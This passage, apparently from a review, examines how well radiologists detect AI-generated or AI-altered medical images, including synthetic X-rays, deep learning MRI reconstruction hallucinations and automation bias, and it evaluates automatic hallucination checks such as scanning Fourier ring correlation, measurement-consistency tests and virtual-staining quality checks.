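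The radiologists first ranked the technical quality of the ChatGPT set without knowing what the study was about. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 7 of the 17 (41%) identified AI-generated images. Once they knew that some images were synthetic, the radiologists distinguished real images from synthetic ones with a mean accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92% on the ChatGPT images and from 62% to 78% on the RoentGen images. Years of experience made no difference, but specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists.

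The 41% detection figure from before the warning is a share of radiologists, while the 75% figure from after it is a share of images, so the two can't be compared to show how much the warning improved detection. The 41% is more worrying for a hospital, because ten radiologists looked at the images closely enough to rank their quality and did not report that any were artificial.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the task harder in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*. They used two general-purpose image generators to produce 1,280 chest X-rays, each showing one of four conditions, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. The generators made half of these from only a text description based on a real radiology report. For the other half, they also had a real X-ray of a healthy person of the same sex and similar age, and had to add the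 disease. Four radiologists viewed the synthetic images mixed with 320 real X-rays of patients with the same conditions, and judged one at a time whether each was real or synthetic.

The radiologists caught 45% of the synthetic images and wrongly called 7.6% of the real ones synthetic. They caught 56% of the images made from text alone, but only 34% of those built on a real X-ray. They also differed widely. Going by the paper's counts, one radiologist caught 51% of the images built on a real X-ray and another caught only 12%.

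Each radiologist then went back to the synthetic images he or she had missed among those built on a real X-ray. Each image appeared next to a real X-ray of a patient with the disease, and the radiologist had to say which of the two was synthetic. The radiologists were right in 79% of pairs for one generator and 84% for the other. Comparison clearly helped, but the benefit was somewhat smaller than it appears from these figures, because guessing would have given 50% and the readers knew that exactly one image in each pair was synthetic. The real X-ray also came from a different patient, so readers could use it to spot an artificial look but not to see what the generator had changed.

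Synthetic images made up 80% of the main test, a far higher share than any hospital would see, and that may have affected how suspicious the readers were. Radiologists did better in an earlier study, *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025). They correctly identified 86% of real X-rays and 74% of synthetic ones, and reached 96.7% accuracy when they voted as a group, but few hospitals could have a panel vote on every scan. The paper concluded that generators could not yet produce highly realistic X-rays. That conclusion looks dated given the 2026 results, although the studies used different readers and images.

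In *Performance of Deep Learning Reconstruction for Detection of Early Ischemic Changes*, Pula, Korbecki and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers recognise processing by a scanner's own reconstruction software. They took head CT scans of 50 patients with suspected stroke and reconstructed each scan twice, once with an iterative method and once with TrueFidelity at its highest strength. Four readers with 5 to 10 years' experience in neuroradiology assessed all 100 sets without labels.

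The readers identified the reconstruction method correctly 72% of the time. They recognised 77% of the deep learning images, but also mistook a third of the conventional images for AI. Individual accuracy ranged from 57% to 81%, with no consistent link to experience. The readers rated the deep learning images higher for quality, but their accuracy in detecting early strokes did not differ significantly between the two methods (80% with deep learning, 76% without). Pula and colleagues say that readers who can often tell the methods apart are not truly blind, so their quality ratings may partly reflect their opinion of AI.

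Radiologists' ability to recognize an altered image matters less for oversight than the number of studies on it might suggest, because a hospital can simply label the image. A radiologist can also know that software processed a scan without knowing whether the result is right.

### A real scan with one altered detail

A wholly synthetic X-ray can contain clues that it is fake anywhere in the image. Tordjman says such images look "too perfect", with overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and lungs that are too symmetrical. A real scan with one altered detail keeps the patient's own spine and lungs, so most of those clues are missing. This is probably why Wang's readers did so much worse on images built on a real X-ray.

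*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that adds a chosen abnormality to a real chest X-ray and leaves the rest of the anatomy largely unchanged. A radiology resident and a board-certified radiologist each assessed 400 edited images, and judged 93% of the total to look realistic. When the researchers mixed edited images with real follow-up X-rays, the figure for the edited ones was 97%. For six of the eight abnormalities tested, the readers saw the intended finding in 89% to 99% of the images. However, the readers were rating realism and listing findings, and nobody had asked them to look for the alteration.

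Edits meant to add fluid to the lungs also produced an enlarged heart in 92% of cases. The two often occur together in real patients, because a failing heart can cause the fluid. Radiologists normally gain confidence when one finding explains another, so a network that has learned which findings go together can add a false finding along with a second one that seems to confirm it.

Even these edited X-rays are an imperfect model of what happens in a scanner. Cooke's team requested each abnormality, whereas a reconstruction network adds or removes structures unprompted and also changes the texture of the whole image. A radiologist might recognise the altered texture and still miss a false detail, because the detail has the same texture as everything around it.

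### Locating the false structure

A radiologist who knows that software has altered an image still has to judge which structures in it are real. According to *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026), readers cannot easily spot hallucinations without a true image for comparison. This claim is expert opinion rather than a measured result, but a published case illustrates it.

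*Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* (Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, 2024) describes a 30-year-old man with pain in his right hip. Doctors in Bern injected contrast agent into the joint and scanned it under traction, which pulls on the leg to separate the joint surfaces. They scanned the same view twice. The conventional series took 3 minutes and 3 seconds. The accelerated series took a minute less and used fewer measurements, from which Siemens's Deep Resolve Boost reconstructed the images.

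The hip looked intact on the conventional series. On the accelerated series, some of the cartilage appeared to be peeling away, and the upper outer part of the femoral head, the ball of the joint, appeared to have a diffuse cartilage defect. This apparent damage continued through at least 11 consecutive images. Radiologists often check whether a suspicious spot continues on neighbouring slices, because random noise rarely does. In this case, that check would have made the false finding more convincing.

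Bosbach and colleagues identified the error by comparing the accelerated series with the conventional one, which they took as correct. A department that ran only the accelerated series to save the minute would have had nothing to compare it with. Delfino and colleagues cite the case as an example of why such errors are hard to identify, because they can reflect both the patient being scanned and the scans used to train the network.

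The evidence is not conclusive. The report describes no arthroscopy, in which a surgeon looks into the joint with a camera, so the only evidence that the cartilage was healthy is the conventional series. The two series also differed in resolution as well as reconstruction. The accelerated series had a resolution of 0.24 × 0.27 mm, compared with 0.44 × 0.63 mm for the conventional one, so in principle it could have shown real damage that the coarser images missed. A conventional reconstruction of the accelerated measurements, even a noisy one, would have helped to settle whether the damage was real.

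Marka, Meurer and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning and conventional hip MRI*, did use arthroscopy as the reference standard. They scanned 32 patients before hip surgery and produced the deep learning images with a Philips product. These images again had a higher resolution than the conventional ones. Three radiologists and the surgeon read both versions, at least four weeks apart. With deep learning they found more of the real cartilage lesions (42% against 37%) but correctly cleared slightly fewer healthy areas (79% against 81%). The drop was largest, from 47% to 37%, in the upper outer part of the femoral head, the same region as in the Bern case.

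Differences in how one radiologist interpreted the sharper images are at least as likely an explanation for this as hallucination on a larger scale than the Bern error. That radiologist reported damage in the region in 9 more patients on the deep learning images than on the conventional ones, while the other two reported it in only 1 and 2 more. If the software had drawn obvious false defects into many of the scans, all three should have reported more of them. The radiologists also raised many false alarms there on the conventional images.

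There is little direct evidence on how often radiologists would catch a false structure without a reference image, and the closest test comes from pathology. In the prostate study by van Lohuizen and colleagues, the radiologist who looked for changed findings had the full-data image alongside, so the study does not measure this.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Quality and Hallucination Assessment for Virtual Tissue Staining and Digital Pathology*, asked three board-certified pathologists to judge virtually stained tissue without seeing the real stain. The kidney analysis covered 127 images on which the pathologists had reached a consensus. Well-trained networks produced 66 of them, and the other 61 came from networks that the researchers had stopped training too early. The pathologists scored the nuclei, the cytoplasm and the space outside the cells from 1 to 4, and an average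 above 2 counted as acceptable.

The pathologists accepted almost all the images from the well-trained networks. They rejected images from the poor networks that had visible faults, but accepted others that looked realistic even though they did not match the real tissue. The same happened with lung tissue. The study shows that experts can accept a convincing false image, but it does not establish how often they would miss one in hospital use. The researchers treated every image from a poor network as hallucinated, so some of those the pathologists accepted may have contained only harmless errors. The pathologists were also rating stain quality and had not been asked to mark invented cells or make a diagnosis.

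Erased structures are probably harder to notice than added ones, because the reader has nothing to point at. In the low-dose scans that Njølstad and colleagues studied, readers missed many small liver lesions.

Because false lesions are rare, most of the lesions that radiologists distrust may be real. Suppose that 1,000 apparent lesions include 5 false ones, and that radiologists distrust 40% of the false lesions and 5% of the real ones. They will distrust 2 false lesions and about 50 real ones, so 96% of their doubts will be mistaken. Each mistaken doubt could lead to a repeat scan or, worse, leave a real lesion untreated. These percentages are invented, but a hospital can measure its own with the paired images from its acceptance test. Radiologists would see only the altered image and mark every structure they distrust, and the team would check the marks against the reference image. The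 count should include both the real lesions that radiologists doubted and the false ones they believed.

### Resisting a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. In radiology, researchers have studied it mainly with software that adds a mark or a score to an unaltered image.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews how AI affects doctors' reasoning and considers a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest demonstration. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard code that guides the patient's follow-up. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the researchers had prepared themselves but presented as an AI system's. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist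 Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that accuracy was much lower on the mammograms with wrong suggestions, even among radiologists with more than 15 years' experience on average.

The experiment exaggerates the problem in two ways. Three in ten of its suggestions were wrong, which Sánchez points out is far more than with clinical software. The comparison is also with mammograms that had a correct suggestion, so the fall includes both the loss of good advice and the harm done by bad advice.

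Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, used a real product, mdbrain, and a fairer comparison. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery, on 20 MRI scans of the brain's blood vessels. Each radiologist read every scan once with the software's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless feature, usually a loop in a vessel or a normal widening where a branch begins. The radiologists did not know the purpose of the study. Before they started, the researchers showed them five examples of correct marks and told them to look at the software's marks before the original images.

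The table compares the two experiments. For the aneurysm study, it gives the number of readings in which the radiologist was certain there was no aneurysm where the software had wrongly marked one.

| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion → wrong suggestion | Certain that no aneurysm was present: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 79.7% → 19.8% | 19 of 30 → 7 of 30 |
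| Moderately experienced | 81.3% → 24.8% | 18 of 30 → 14 of 30 |
| Most experienced | 82.3% → 45.5% | 19 of 30 → 19 of 30 |

False marks also led the least experienced radiologists to recommend a follow-up MRI more often, in 21 of the 30 readings with the software compared with 9 of the 30 without it. But the software helped them find 100% of the real aneurysms, up from 69%. Across all nine radiologists, the average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. The study is small, and for all but one of the scans the reference diagnosis was the consensus of two senior neuroradiologists, without confirmation by catheter angiography, the most reliable test.

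The most experienced readers were misled much less by false aneurysm marks than by wrong BI-RADS categories on mammograms. One possible reason is that a false mark is easy to check. A neuroradiologist can follow the artery from slice to slice and see that the supposed bulge is a loop. Choosing between neighbouring categories requires more judgement.

A missing mark can also mislead readers. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI had failed to mark fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

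### When the image itself is the suggestion

In all these experiments, the evidence against the software was still on the screen. The artery was visible next to the false mark, and the mammograms still showed the unmarked cancers. With an altered image, the error is in the evidence itself. A radiologist who reported peeling cartilage from the accelerated series in Bern would have described the picture accurately. That mistake would not count as automation bias, because the series contained no contrary evidence to overlook, so eliminating automation bias would not prevent it. For the same reason, the senior readers' good performance in the aneurysm study is no reason to expect them to detect the error in an altered image.

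The experiments apply better when other evidence contradicts the altered image, such as an earlier scan, another series from the same examination, or the patient's symptoms. The radiologist then has to decide which evidence to believe, and may favour the altered image because it looks better. Granstedt and colleagues warn that a network's output can seem more useful than the underlying measurements justify, which can mislead a reader's intuition. Nobody appears to have measured how often radiologists trust the sharper of two conflicting images.

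The result on unmarked cancers is also relevant to review by exception. If an automatic check flags suspect images, staff may come to treat unflagged images as safe and examine them less carefully than they would without the check.

Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up a positive mark for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. A false lesion in an altered image could put even more pressure on a radiologist, because it stays in the patient's record, where any later expert can see it. Radiologists may therefore suspect some altered images without ever rejecting them.

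### What experience, training and warnings can change

Experience helps most when a reader can check the AI's output against something else, as the senior neuroradiologists did. Tordjman's team and Pula's team found that experience had no clear benefit for recognising AI images. In Wang's study, the radiologist with 4 years' experience caught the fewest images built on a real X-ray, and the one with 20 years did best in the paired comparison, but four readers are too few to establish a pattern. A radiologist who knows anatomy should notice a false structure that breaks anatomical rules, such as a vessel that leads nowhere. But networks learn from real scans, so many of their errors will follow those rules.

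Training can teach radiologists to recognize the signs a particular program tends to leave, and Tordjman's team has published a set of synthetic X-rays with quizzes for this. But looking for bones that are too smooth will not help with a hip scan in which only the cartilage is wrong, and the supplier's next update can change the signs. Wang and colleagues suggest teaching with pairs of real and synthetic images, but did not test this. A hospital could teach in a similar way with altered and reference images from its own scanner, including every failure found so far. This could teach radiologists where the software tends to fail and when to ask for the fallback image, though it would not make false structures visible.

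General education about AI is not enough to protect physicians from its errors. Sánchez reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model in three of six written cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unmodified suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the course reduced the harm.

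Warnings have a similar limit, because a notice that appears on every image does not show which image is wrong. Delfino and colleagues consider knowing when AI has reconstructed or enhanced an image essential to interpreting it accurately. But Wang's readers knew they were looking for synthetic images and still missed more than half. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether it seemed to come from AI or a human expert. This suggests that knowing a machine is involved does not make people much more careful.

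A warning is more useful if it specifies the error and what to do about it. For example, it could read, "Accelerated hip scans from this machine have shown false cartilage defects on the femoral head. Confirm on the conventional series before reporting." This works only if someone has acquired a conventional series. A vague warning about hallucinations could do harm, because radiologists who cannot tell which lesions are false may start to discount real ones.

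Dratsch suggests safeguards against automation bias, including making users feel accountable for their decisions. A radiologist who feels accountable may look again at an unaltered mammogram. This helps much less when the radiologist has only the altered image, because a second look shows the same false structure.

A hospital can reasonably expect a trained reviewer who sees only the altered image to reject gross failures, such as blurred tissue or missing anatomy, but it should not rely on that reviewer to catch errors that look plausible. Per-image review of the Bern hip scan would have satisfied a policy that requires a human in the loop, but a reviewer who had only the accelerated series would probably have accepted it.

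## Automatic checks for added and missing structures

A reviewer who sees only the altered image will probably accept a convincing false structure, so software that detects such errors would be valuable. The usual image-quality scores detect them poorly. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) deliberately caused two MRI networks to produce reconstructions with false lines, and found that the usual scores could not distinguish these images from faithful ones.

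More specialised checks fall into two groups. Some compare the altered image with a reference image. Few patients have both, so a hospital can use these checks only on those patients, in its acceptance test and at intervals afterwards. The other checks can run on every scan, but have to infer errors from indirect signs.

| Check | What it measures | What it needs besides the altered image | When it can run |
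|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning Fourier ring correlation | Local agreement at each level of detail | Reference image | In tests |
| Hallucination index | Overall difference in the distribution of image values | Reference image | In tests |
| Hallucination map | Errors in the part of the image that the scanner did not measure | Reference image and a model of the scanner | In tests |
| Measurement consistency | Fit between the image and the scanner's data | Raw measurements and a model of the scanner | On every scan |
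| Uncertainty estimate | How much the answer could vary | Repeated runs, or earlier scans with references | On every scan |
| Unfamiliar-input detection | Distance from the training scans | A record of the training scans | On every scan |
| Second program | Differences in findings between two versions of a scan | Conventional image of the same scan | On every scan |

### Scanning Fourier ring correlation

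*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* describes scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), a method that FDA researchers based on two observations. Plausible errors are usually small, so correct pixels outweigh them when a program compares whole images. The errors also tend to appear at an intermediate level of detail. The coarse outlines of an altered image and its reference nearly always agree, while the finest detail is mostly noise and rarely agrees.

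The check has five steps:

1. The software cuts both images into matching square patches. For CT, the researchers used 64 × 64 pixels, or about 3 cm across.
2. It applies a Fourier transform to each patch, which splits the patch into striped patterns from coarse to fine. Patterns of similar fineness form a ring.
3. For each ring, it calculates how closely the two patches agree.
4. It follows the agreement from coarse to fine and finds the frequency at which the curve falls to a fixed level, which was 0.5 for CT.
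5. It flags the patch if the curve reaches that level too early, while the patterns are still fairly coarse.

The agreement in a ring is

FRC = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² × Σ|F₂|²)

where F₁ and F₂ are the Fourier values of the two patches, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and the sums cover every pattern in the ring. Identical patches score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Suppose a ring held only two patterns, with values of 3 and 4 in the reference patch. If the altered patch had 4 and 3, the FRC would be (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96. If it had 4 and −3, the products would cancel and the FRC would be 0.

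The limit in step 5 is called the hallucination threshold. To set it, experts mark hallucinated patches in a few tuning images, and the software records the frequency x at which each patch's curve falls to the fixed level. The threshold is then

x_h = max(x₁, x₂, …, x_k) + ε

where ε is a tiny positive number. Because the formula takes the maximum, the software will flag every patch that the experts marked. It will also flag any correct patch whose curve happens to fall as early.

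For CT, the researchers consulted a medical officer and marked plaque-like spots, indentations and distorted small structures as errors on five slices. This gave a threshold of 0.35 cycles per millimetre. They lowered it to 0.33, which corresponds to a pattern that repeats every 3 mm, because the software still caught all three kinds of error. Patches 96 pixels or more across tended to hide small errors, while patches of 32 pixels or fewer produced more false alarms.

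### What sFRC found in CT and MRI

The CT test used super-resolution networks that restored images from versions with a quarter of the resolution. The researchers trained the networks on smooth images from six patients and tested them on 188 slices (12,032 patches) from another patient. A CT scanner can produce smooth or sharp images from the same measurements, so they tested the networks on both smooth images and sharp ones, which were unlike the training data.

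| Method | Patches flagged, smooth images | Patches flagged, sharp images |
|---|---|---|
| First network | 451 (3.7%) | 787 (6.5%) |
| Second, more advanced network | 502 (4.2%) | 901 (7.5%) |
| Simple interpolation, no network | 36.8% | 39.0% |

The flagged patches included missing fine features, false vessel-like structures and merged small structures. In one place the first network made fat look as dark as air, which could mislead a radiologist because unexpected air can be an important finding. The second network had better PSNR and SSIM than the first but more flags, although the researchers say some of the extra flags may be false alarms.

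Flags for the first network rose by about three-quarters on the sharp images, while flags for simple interpolation barely rose. This suggests that the unfamiliar images made the network less reliable and were not just harder to match.

Interpolation had by far the most flags, even though it adds no false anatomy and its blur is obvious to any reader. A flag therefore shows only that a patch differs from the reference, so the 6.5% does not measure the share of patches with a convincing false structure. The researchers also found that ordinary streaks, distortion and noise cause sFRC to flag most of an image, and recommend simpler measures for such visible faults.

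sFRC also misses errors. In one slice it passed several hallucinated regions of the abdomen that it flagged a few slices further on. An error can spread over several patches, or lie among uniform tissue, and then have too little effect on any single patch. For this reason, the researchers recommend running the check on a whole stack of slices.

The evidence is limited. All the CT test images came from one patient, who also supplied the five tuning slices. Readers have not yet labeled the patches as right or wrong, a step the researchers leave to future work, so the check's sensitivity and specificity are unknown.

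The MRI test was even smaller, with four brain images from a study of children with epilepsy. The researchers kept a third of the measurements and used a network trained on adults. sFRC flagged 43 of the 196 patches, and a medical officer helped confirm that nearly all 43 contained an anomaly, such as a lost fold of the brain's surface. But sFRC also flagged 42 patches from a conventional method that involves no training, so the missing measurements probably mattered more here than the difference between adults and children.

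A hospital could run sFRC on the paired images from its acceptance test and have radiologists look only at the patches it flags. This would work best when both images come from the same measurements. If the reference is a separate scan, breathing or a small shift in position would lower the agreement between the images and cause false alarms.

### The hallucination index and hallucination maps

The hallucination index gives a single number instead of a set of suspect patches. To calculate it, Xia and colleagues add noise to the reference image until it is as noisy as the altered image. They then calculate the Hellinger distance between the two distributions of image values, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. In their example with two PET denoising programs, the one with the higher index produced more false content, although its images looked clearer.

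The index can rank programs, but it has no obvious cut-off for what counts as unsafe, as Granstedt and colleagues also note. Xia and colleagues add that the simple noise model suits PET poorly, and that the index gives a false spot in the liver no more weight than one in a less important place. They suggest calculating it over small regions and giving more weight to critical organs.

A single number can also miss a local error. In the four MRI images, the sFRC researchers calculated an average Hellinger distance of 0.230 for the network's output from a third of the data, and 0.264 for the conventional reconstruction from almost all of it. Lower is better, so the network's images scored better even though they had more local errors. However, the comparison used only four images and comes from the developers of a rival method.

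A hallucination map separates errors that could be detected using the scanner's data from those in the null space, the part of the image that the measurements do not determine. In the earlier example, the scanner records only the sum of two pixels. If the true values are (5,5) and the network returns (9,2), the error is (4,−3). This splits into (0.5,0.5), which changes the sum, and (3.5,−3.5), which does not. The map shows the second part, which comes from the network's learned assumptions rather than the measurements.

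Such a map can help a hospital decide whether to collect more measurements or ask for a better network. But making one requires the true image, a mathematical model of the scanner and a lot of computation, and someone still has to decide how large an error deserves attention. According to *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, even developers may lack the scanner details they need. In the researchers' comparison on the MRI images, the maps and sFRC mostly flagged the same regions, but each missed errors that the other found, and both missed some distorted brain folds.

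### Checking against the scanner's measurements

During routine use there is usually no reference image, but the scanner's own measurements may still exist. A consistency check calculates what the scanner would have recorded if the altered image were correct, and compares this with what it did record. In the notation used earlier, the image x̂ passes if

‖Ax̂ − y‖ < ε

where y is the recorded data, A is the model of the scanner, and ε is now the largest plausible amount of noise.

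This detects real mistakes. If the scanner records a sum of 10 with noise below 1, an altered image of (9,4) fails because its pixels add up to 13. An image of (9,1) matches the sum exactly and passes, even if the patient's true values are (5,5), because the error lies entirely in the null space. An image of (9,1.5) also passes, because noise could explain the mismatch of 0.5.

Iagaru and colleagues prove a limit on the alterations that can pass the check. The true image fits the recorded data to within ε, and so does any altered image that passes, so the data that the two images would produce can differ by at most 2ε. A false structure that would change the data by more than this cannot pass, but smaller changes can, which is why faint lesions in noisy scans are hard to protect.

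To set ε, the hospital or supplier must know how noisy the scanner is. If ε is too large, more errors pass, and if it is too small, the check rejects good images. Iagaru and colleagues could not establish a suitable noise level for the accelerated brain MRI they studied. The supplier is best placed to build this check because it knows how the scanner works and may be the only party with access to the measurements. The hospital should ask whether the check exists, what tolerance it uses, and how long the scanner keeps the data.

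### What theory rules out and what it leaves possible

More sophisticated methods have the same limits as a consistency check. If realistic images with and without a lesion both fit the measurements, a program can estimate which is more likely, but it needs further evidence, such as another series or an earlier scan, to establish which is true.

Iagaru and colleagues measure this ambiguity by the diameter D of the feasible set, which is the distance between the two most different realistic images that fit the same data. In the two-pixel example, if realistic images range from (4,6) to (6,4), D is √8, or about 2.8. Any image the software returns is at least D/2 from one of these two extremes. The midpoint (5,5), for example, is about 1.4 from each. If the software returns (6,4) and the truth is (4,6), the error is the full D. So the largest possible error is between D/2 and D, if the software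 always returns a realistic image that fits the data.

The proofs assume that the scanner model is accurate, the noise has a known limit, and the patient's true image belongs to the set of realistic images. The distance must also reflect what matters clinically, so Iagaru and colleagues measure it within a chosen region instead of over the whole image. In practice they have only a finite collection of images, which may not include the two most different ones. If it doesn't, the calculated D is too small and the result can look more reassuring than it should.

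The theory does not rule out finding errors that contradict the measurements. It also allows two methods that can show when an image is untrustworthy. The first searches an archive for two images that both fit the new patient's data but differ from each other. If it finds such a pair, an expert can compare them to see which details the scan cannot determine. The search worked on satellite images cut into small patches but failed on a collection of more than 16,500 brain MRI slices, where even the closest pairs differed in ways the measurements could detect.

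The second method tests one suspicious detail at a time. Suppose a radiologist worries that the software might have erased a cyst. The test would go as follows:

1. Software checks that the altered image fits the measurements, and a person can also check that it looks realistic.
2. The radiologist chooses a cyst from another patient's scan and places it at the location in question.
3. Software removes the part of the cyst that would have changed the measurements, and blends in what remains.
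4. The radiologist judges whether the result still looks like a real cyst.

If what remains still looks real, a patient with such a cyst could produce the same measurements, so the altered image cannot rule it out. If what remains no longer looks real, a true cyst would have left a trace in the data, and the radiologist can trust that it is absent. The same procedure can test whether a visible structure might be false, by replacing it with normal tissue.

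Iagaru and colleagues tried this on simulated brain MRI scans with eightfold acceleration. They added and removed blood vessels, replaced a ventricle (one of the brain's fluid-filled spaces) and added a cyst of the pineal gland. All the edited images looked realistic, and the network's reconstructions showed none of the changes. If a patient had really had the cyst, the network would have erased it and a consistency check would have passed the result. A larger mass, however, lost so much in step 3 that it no longer resembled the original, though the researchers were unsure whether it might still pass as real.

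The method is slow, relies on an expert's opinion in step 4, and needs the raw measurements and a linear model of the scanner. A hospital could hardly use it on every scan, but it could help a supplier show which kinds of lesion are safe at a given acceleration. The experiments used simplified data from a single simulated receiving coil, but clinical scanners have many coils, so a supplier would have to repeat the experiments with its own scanner.

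### Estimating uncertainty

Some networks can produce several different images from the same measurements. If a spot appears in only some of them, the software can colour that region as uncertain. This helps when the network has learned to produce several possible answers, but it fails when the network makes the same mistake every time. For example, a network that always turns a reading of 10 into (5,5) shows no variation, even for a patient whose true values are (9,1). Iagaru and colleagues warn that such uncertainty estimates can present hallucinations as high-confidence features.

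Calibration can make the estimates more reliable. Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, use conformal prediction to put a range around each feature of an image, such as an edge or a piece of texture. They start with a rough guess at the range, then use calibration images for which they know the true values to measure how far each range would have to stretch to include the true value. With 99 calibration images and a target of 90%, the software uses the 90th smallest stretch. For a new image from the same source, the true value of a feature will then fall outside its range at most 10% of the time.

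The guarantee holds however the network works, but only if the new patient resembles the calibration patients. It also holds only on average. If 10 in every 1,000 patients have a rare tumour, the ranges could be wrong for all 10, and for 90 other patients, and still meet the 90% target. A radiologist can use wide ranges to see where to be careful, but a particular lesion may not be real even where the range is narrow.

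CHEM's hallucination score measures how far the true value lies outside the range, so it needs a reference image and is suitable only for testing. The ranges themselves can be computed during live use. Li and colleagues tested the method on images of galaxies and everyday photographs, and its performance on medical images is still unknown.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Networks tend to do worse on images unlike their training data, so a program can compare each new scan with the training scans and flag the outliers. It might catch a child's scan processed by software trained on adults, a scan showing a metal implant, or one taken with the wrong protocol. Xia and colleagues list such mismatches among the main causes of hallucinations.

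Unfamiliarity is nevertheless a poor indicator of error. *Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology* (Oh, Falahkheirkhah and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a hallucination. The paper's networks lost only a little quality on unfamiliar tissue images and rarely failed outright, so a program that rejected all of these images would mostly reject good ones. Networks can also make errors on familiar images, because the input may be ambiguous or the network may have learned one of many rules that fit its training data equally well. The sFRC results support this, since 451 patches were flagged in the smooth images that matched the training data.

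Even recognising unfamiliar images is unreliable. Iagaru and colleagues point out that the available guarantees cover only particular networks, inputs or problems. A network might replace a small rare tumour with normal tissue, yet the tumour may be hard to notice in an otherwise ordinary scan. This check is best used to enforce the limits of the hospital's approval, for example by stopping software meant for adults from processing children's scans. The age in the patient's record is often more reliable for this than an analysis of the pixels.

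### Quality checks for virtual staining

Virtual staining needs its own checks, because no reliable equations connect the undyed tissue to its stained appearance. Huang and colleagues' system, AQuA, uses a second network in place of the equations. It translates a virtually stained image back into an image of undyed tissue, then virtually stains that image again. It repeats this cycle five times and passes the sequence to a classifier, which accepts or rejects the original virtually stained image. The check takes one or two seconds for each microscope view and does not need a real stain.

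Huang and colleagues set the threshold so that AQuA detected every bad image in a validation set, then tested it on new images. On about 2,100 kidney images, its accuracy was 99.8%, and it detected 99.8% of the bad ones. On about 2,400 lung images, the figures were 97.8% and 99.5%. AQuA also correctly classified all 127 kidney images on which the three pathologists had reached a consensus, including the convincing images from poor networks that the pathologists had accepted.

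But the test was easier than the task AQuA would have in a hospital. AQuA had to separate images made by well-trained networks from those made by undertrained ones, whereas a hospital would use only a well-trained network and would want to know which of its images are wrong. Oh and colleagues object that well-trained networks hallucinate too. In the kidney comparison, AQuA accepted every image from the well-trained networks, and the researchers counted all of these as correct. AQuA did recognise failures from a different kind of faulty network that it had never seen, but that network had missed many cell nuclei and produced blurry features, so the result is weak evidence that AQuA can detect subtle errors.

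Oh and colleagues propose a check called Neural Hallucination Precursor, which uses the lists of numbers that each layer of the staining network produces as it processes an image. The researchers store these lists for a set of calibration images, excluding images that matched the real stain poorly. When a new image arrives, the software measures how far its list is from the nearest stored ones, and a large distance suggests a hallucination. The check does not require translating the image back and forth. However, the stored lists only apply to the network that produced them, so a supplier would have to rebuild the collection after retraining the network.

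To grade the check, Oh and colleagues have it reject images in order, starting with the most suspicious, and measure the average quality of those that remain. A score of 0 means the order is no better than random, and 1 means it is perfect. This is the right thing to test, because it concerns individual images from a working network. The weakness is that, by default, they measure quality with PSNR, SSIM and a similar perceptual score. These can all stay high when a few cells are wrong, so a check tuned to predict them will miss the same errors.

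They report that the method worked across different organs, types of staining and networks. They also found that when a network hallucinated less, its hallucinations were not always easier to detect. A laboratory choosing between two products should therefore test each one together with its check. A product with slightly more errors could be safer if its check catches most of them.

### Comparing two versions with a second program

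A second program can look for disease in both the conventional and the altered image, and flag the scan if its findings differ. Xia and colleagues describe this approach for tests in which the conventional image is a full-dose reference. A hospital could adapt it for live use by reconstructing the same measurements twice, once conventionally and once with the AI. The conventional image may be grainy, but it contains nothing a network learned from other patients.

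The check needs to compare the two versions lesion by lesion. Some studies instead measure how much the outlined areas overlap, using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If the program outlines the same two real lesions of 100 pixels each in both images, and a false lesion of 20 pixels in the altered one, the Dice coefficient is 2 × 200 / (200 + 220) = 0.95. This looks like excellent agreement despite the false lesion.

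This check finds only the diseases the program was trained to find. It also misses any lesion that a low dose or a fast scan has hidden in both the original and the altered image, because there is no difference to flag. When a lesion is visible only in the altered image, the software may have invented it or may have revealed a real one by removing noise, so the difference is a good reason to review the images but does not show which one is right.

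The program may also flag harmless changes in texture. In the prostate MRI study, the detection program's findings agreed only weakly with the radiologist's, so a hospital should expect many false alarms.

A more general program could look for anything odd. Li and colleagues describe using a large language model to score restored images from 1 to 5 for hallucinations, and training smaller networks to predict those scores. These scores correlated well with the judgement of 11 people. They caution that the language model may itself hallucinate. People also struggle to notice plausible errors, so agreement with their judgement is a weak test unless they can compare the restored image with the true one.

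### Choosing a threshold

Nearly all these checks produce a number, and someone has to decide what value is bad enough to flag. That choice can change the result. The sFRC researchers tested an advanced CT method that had reconstructed an image from only 36 X-ray views. With a threshold of 0.33 and patches of 64 pixels, they found nothing wrong. With a threshold of 0.50 and patches of 48 pixels, the software flagged several regions, and a medical officer confirmed errors that included false dark bands and a distorted bowel.

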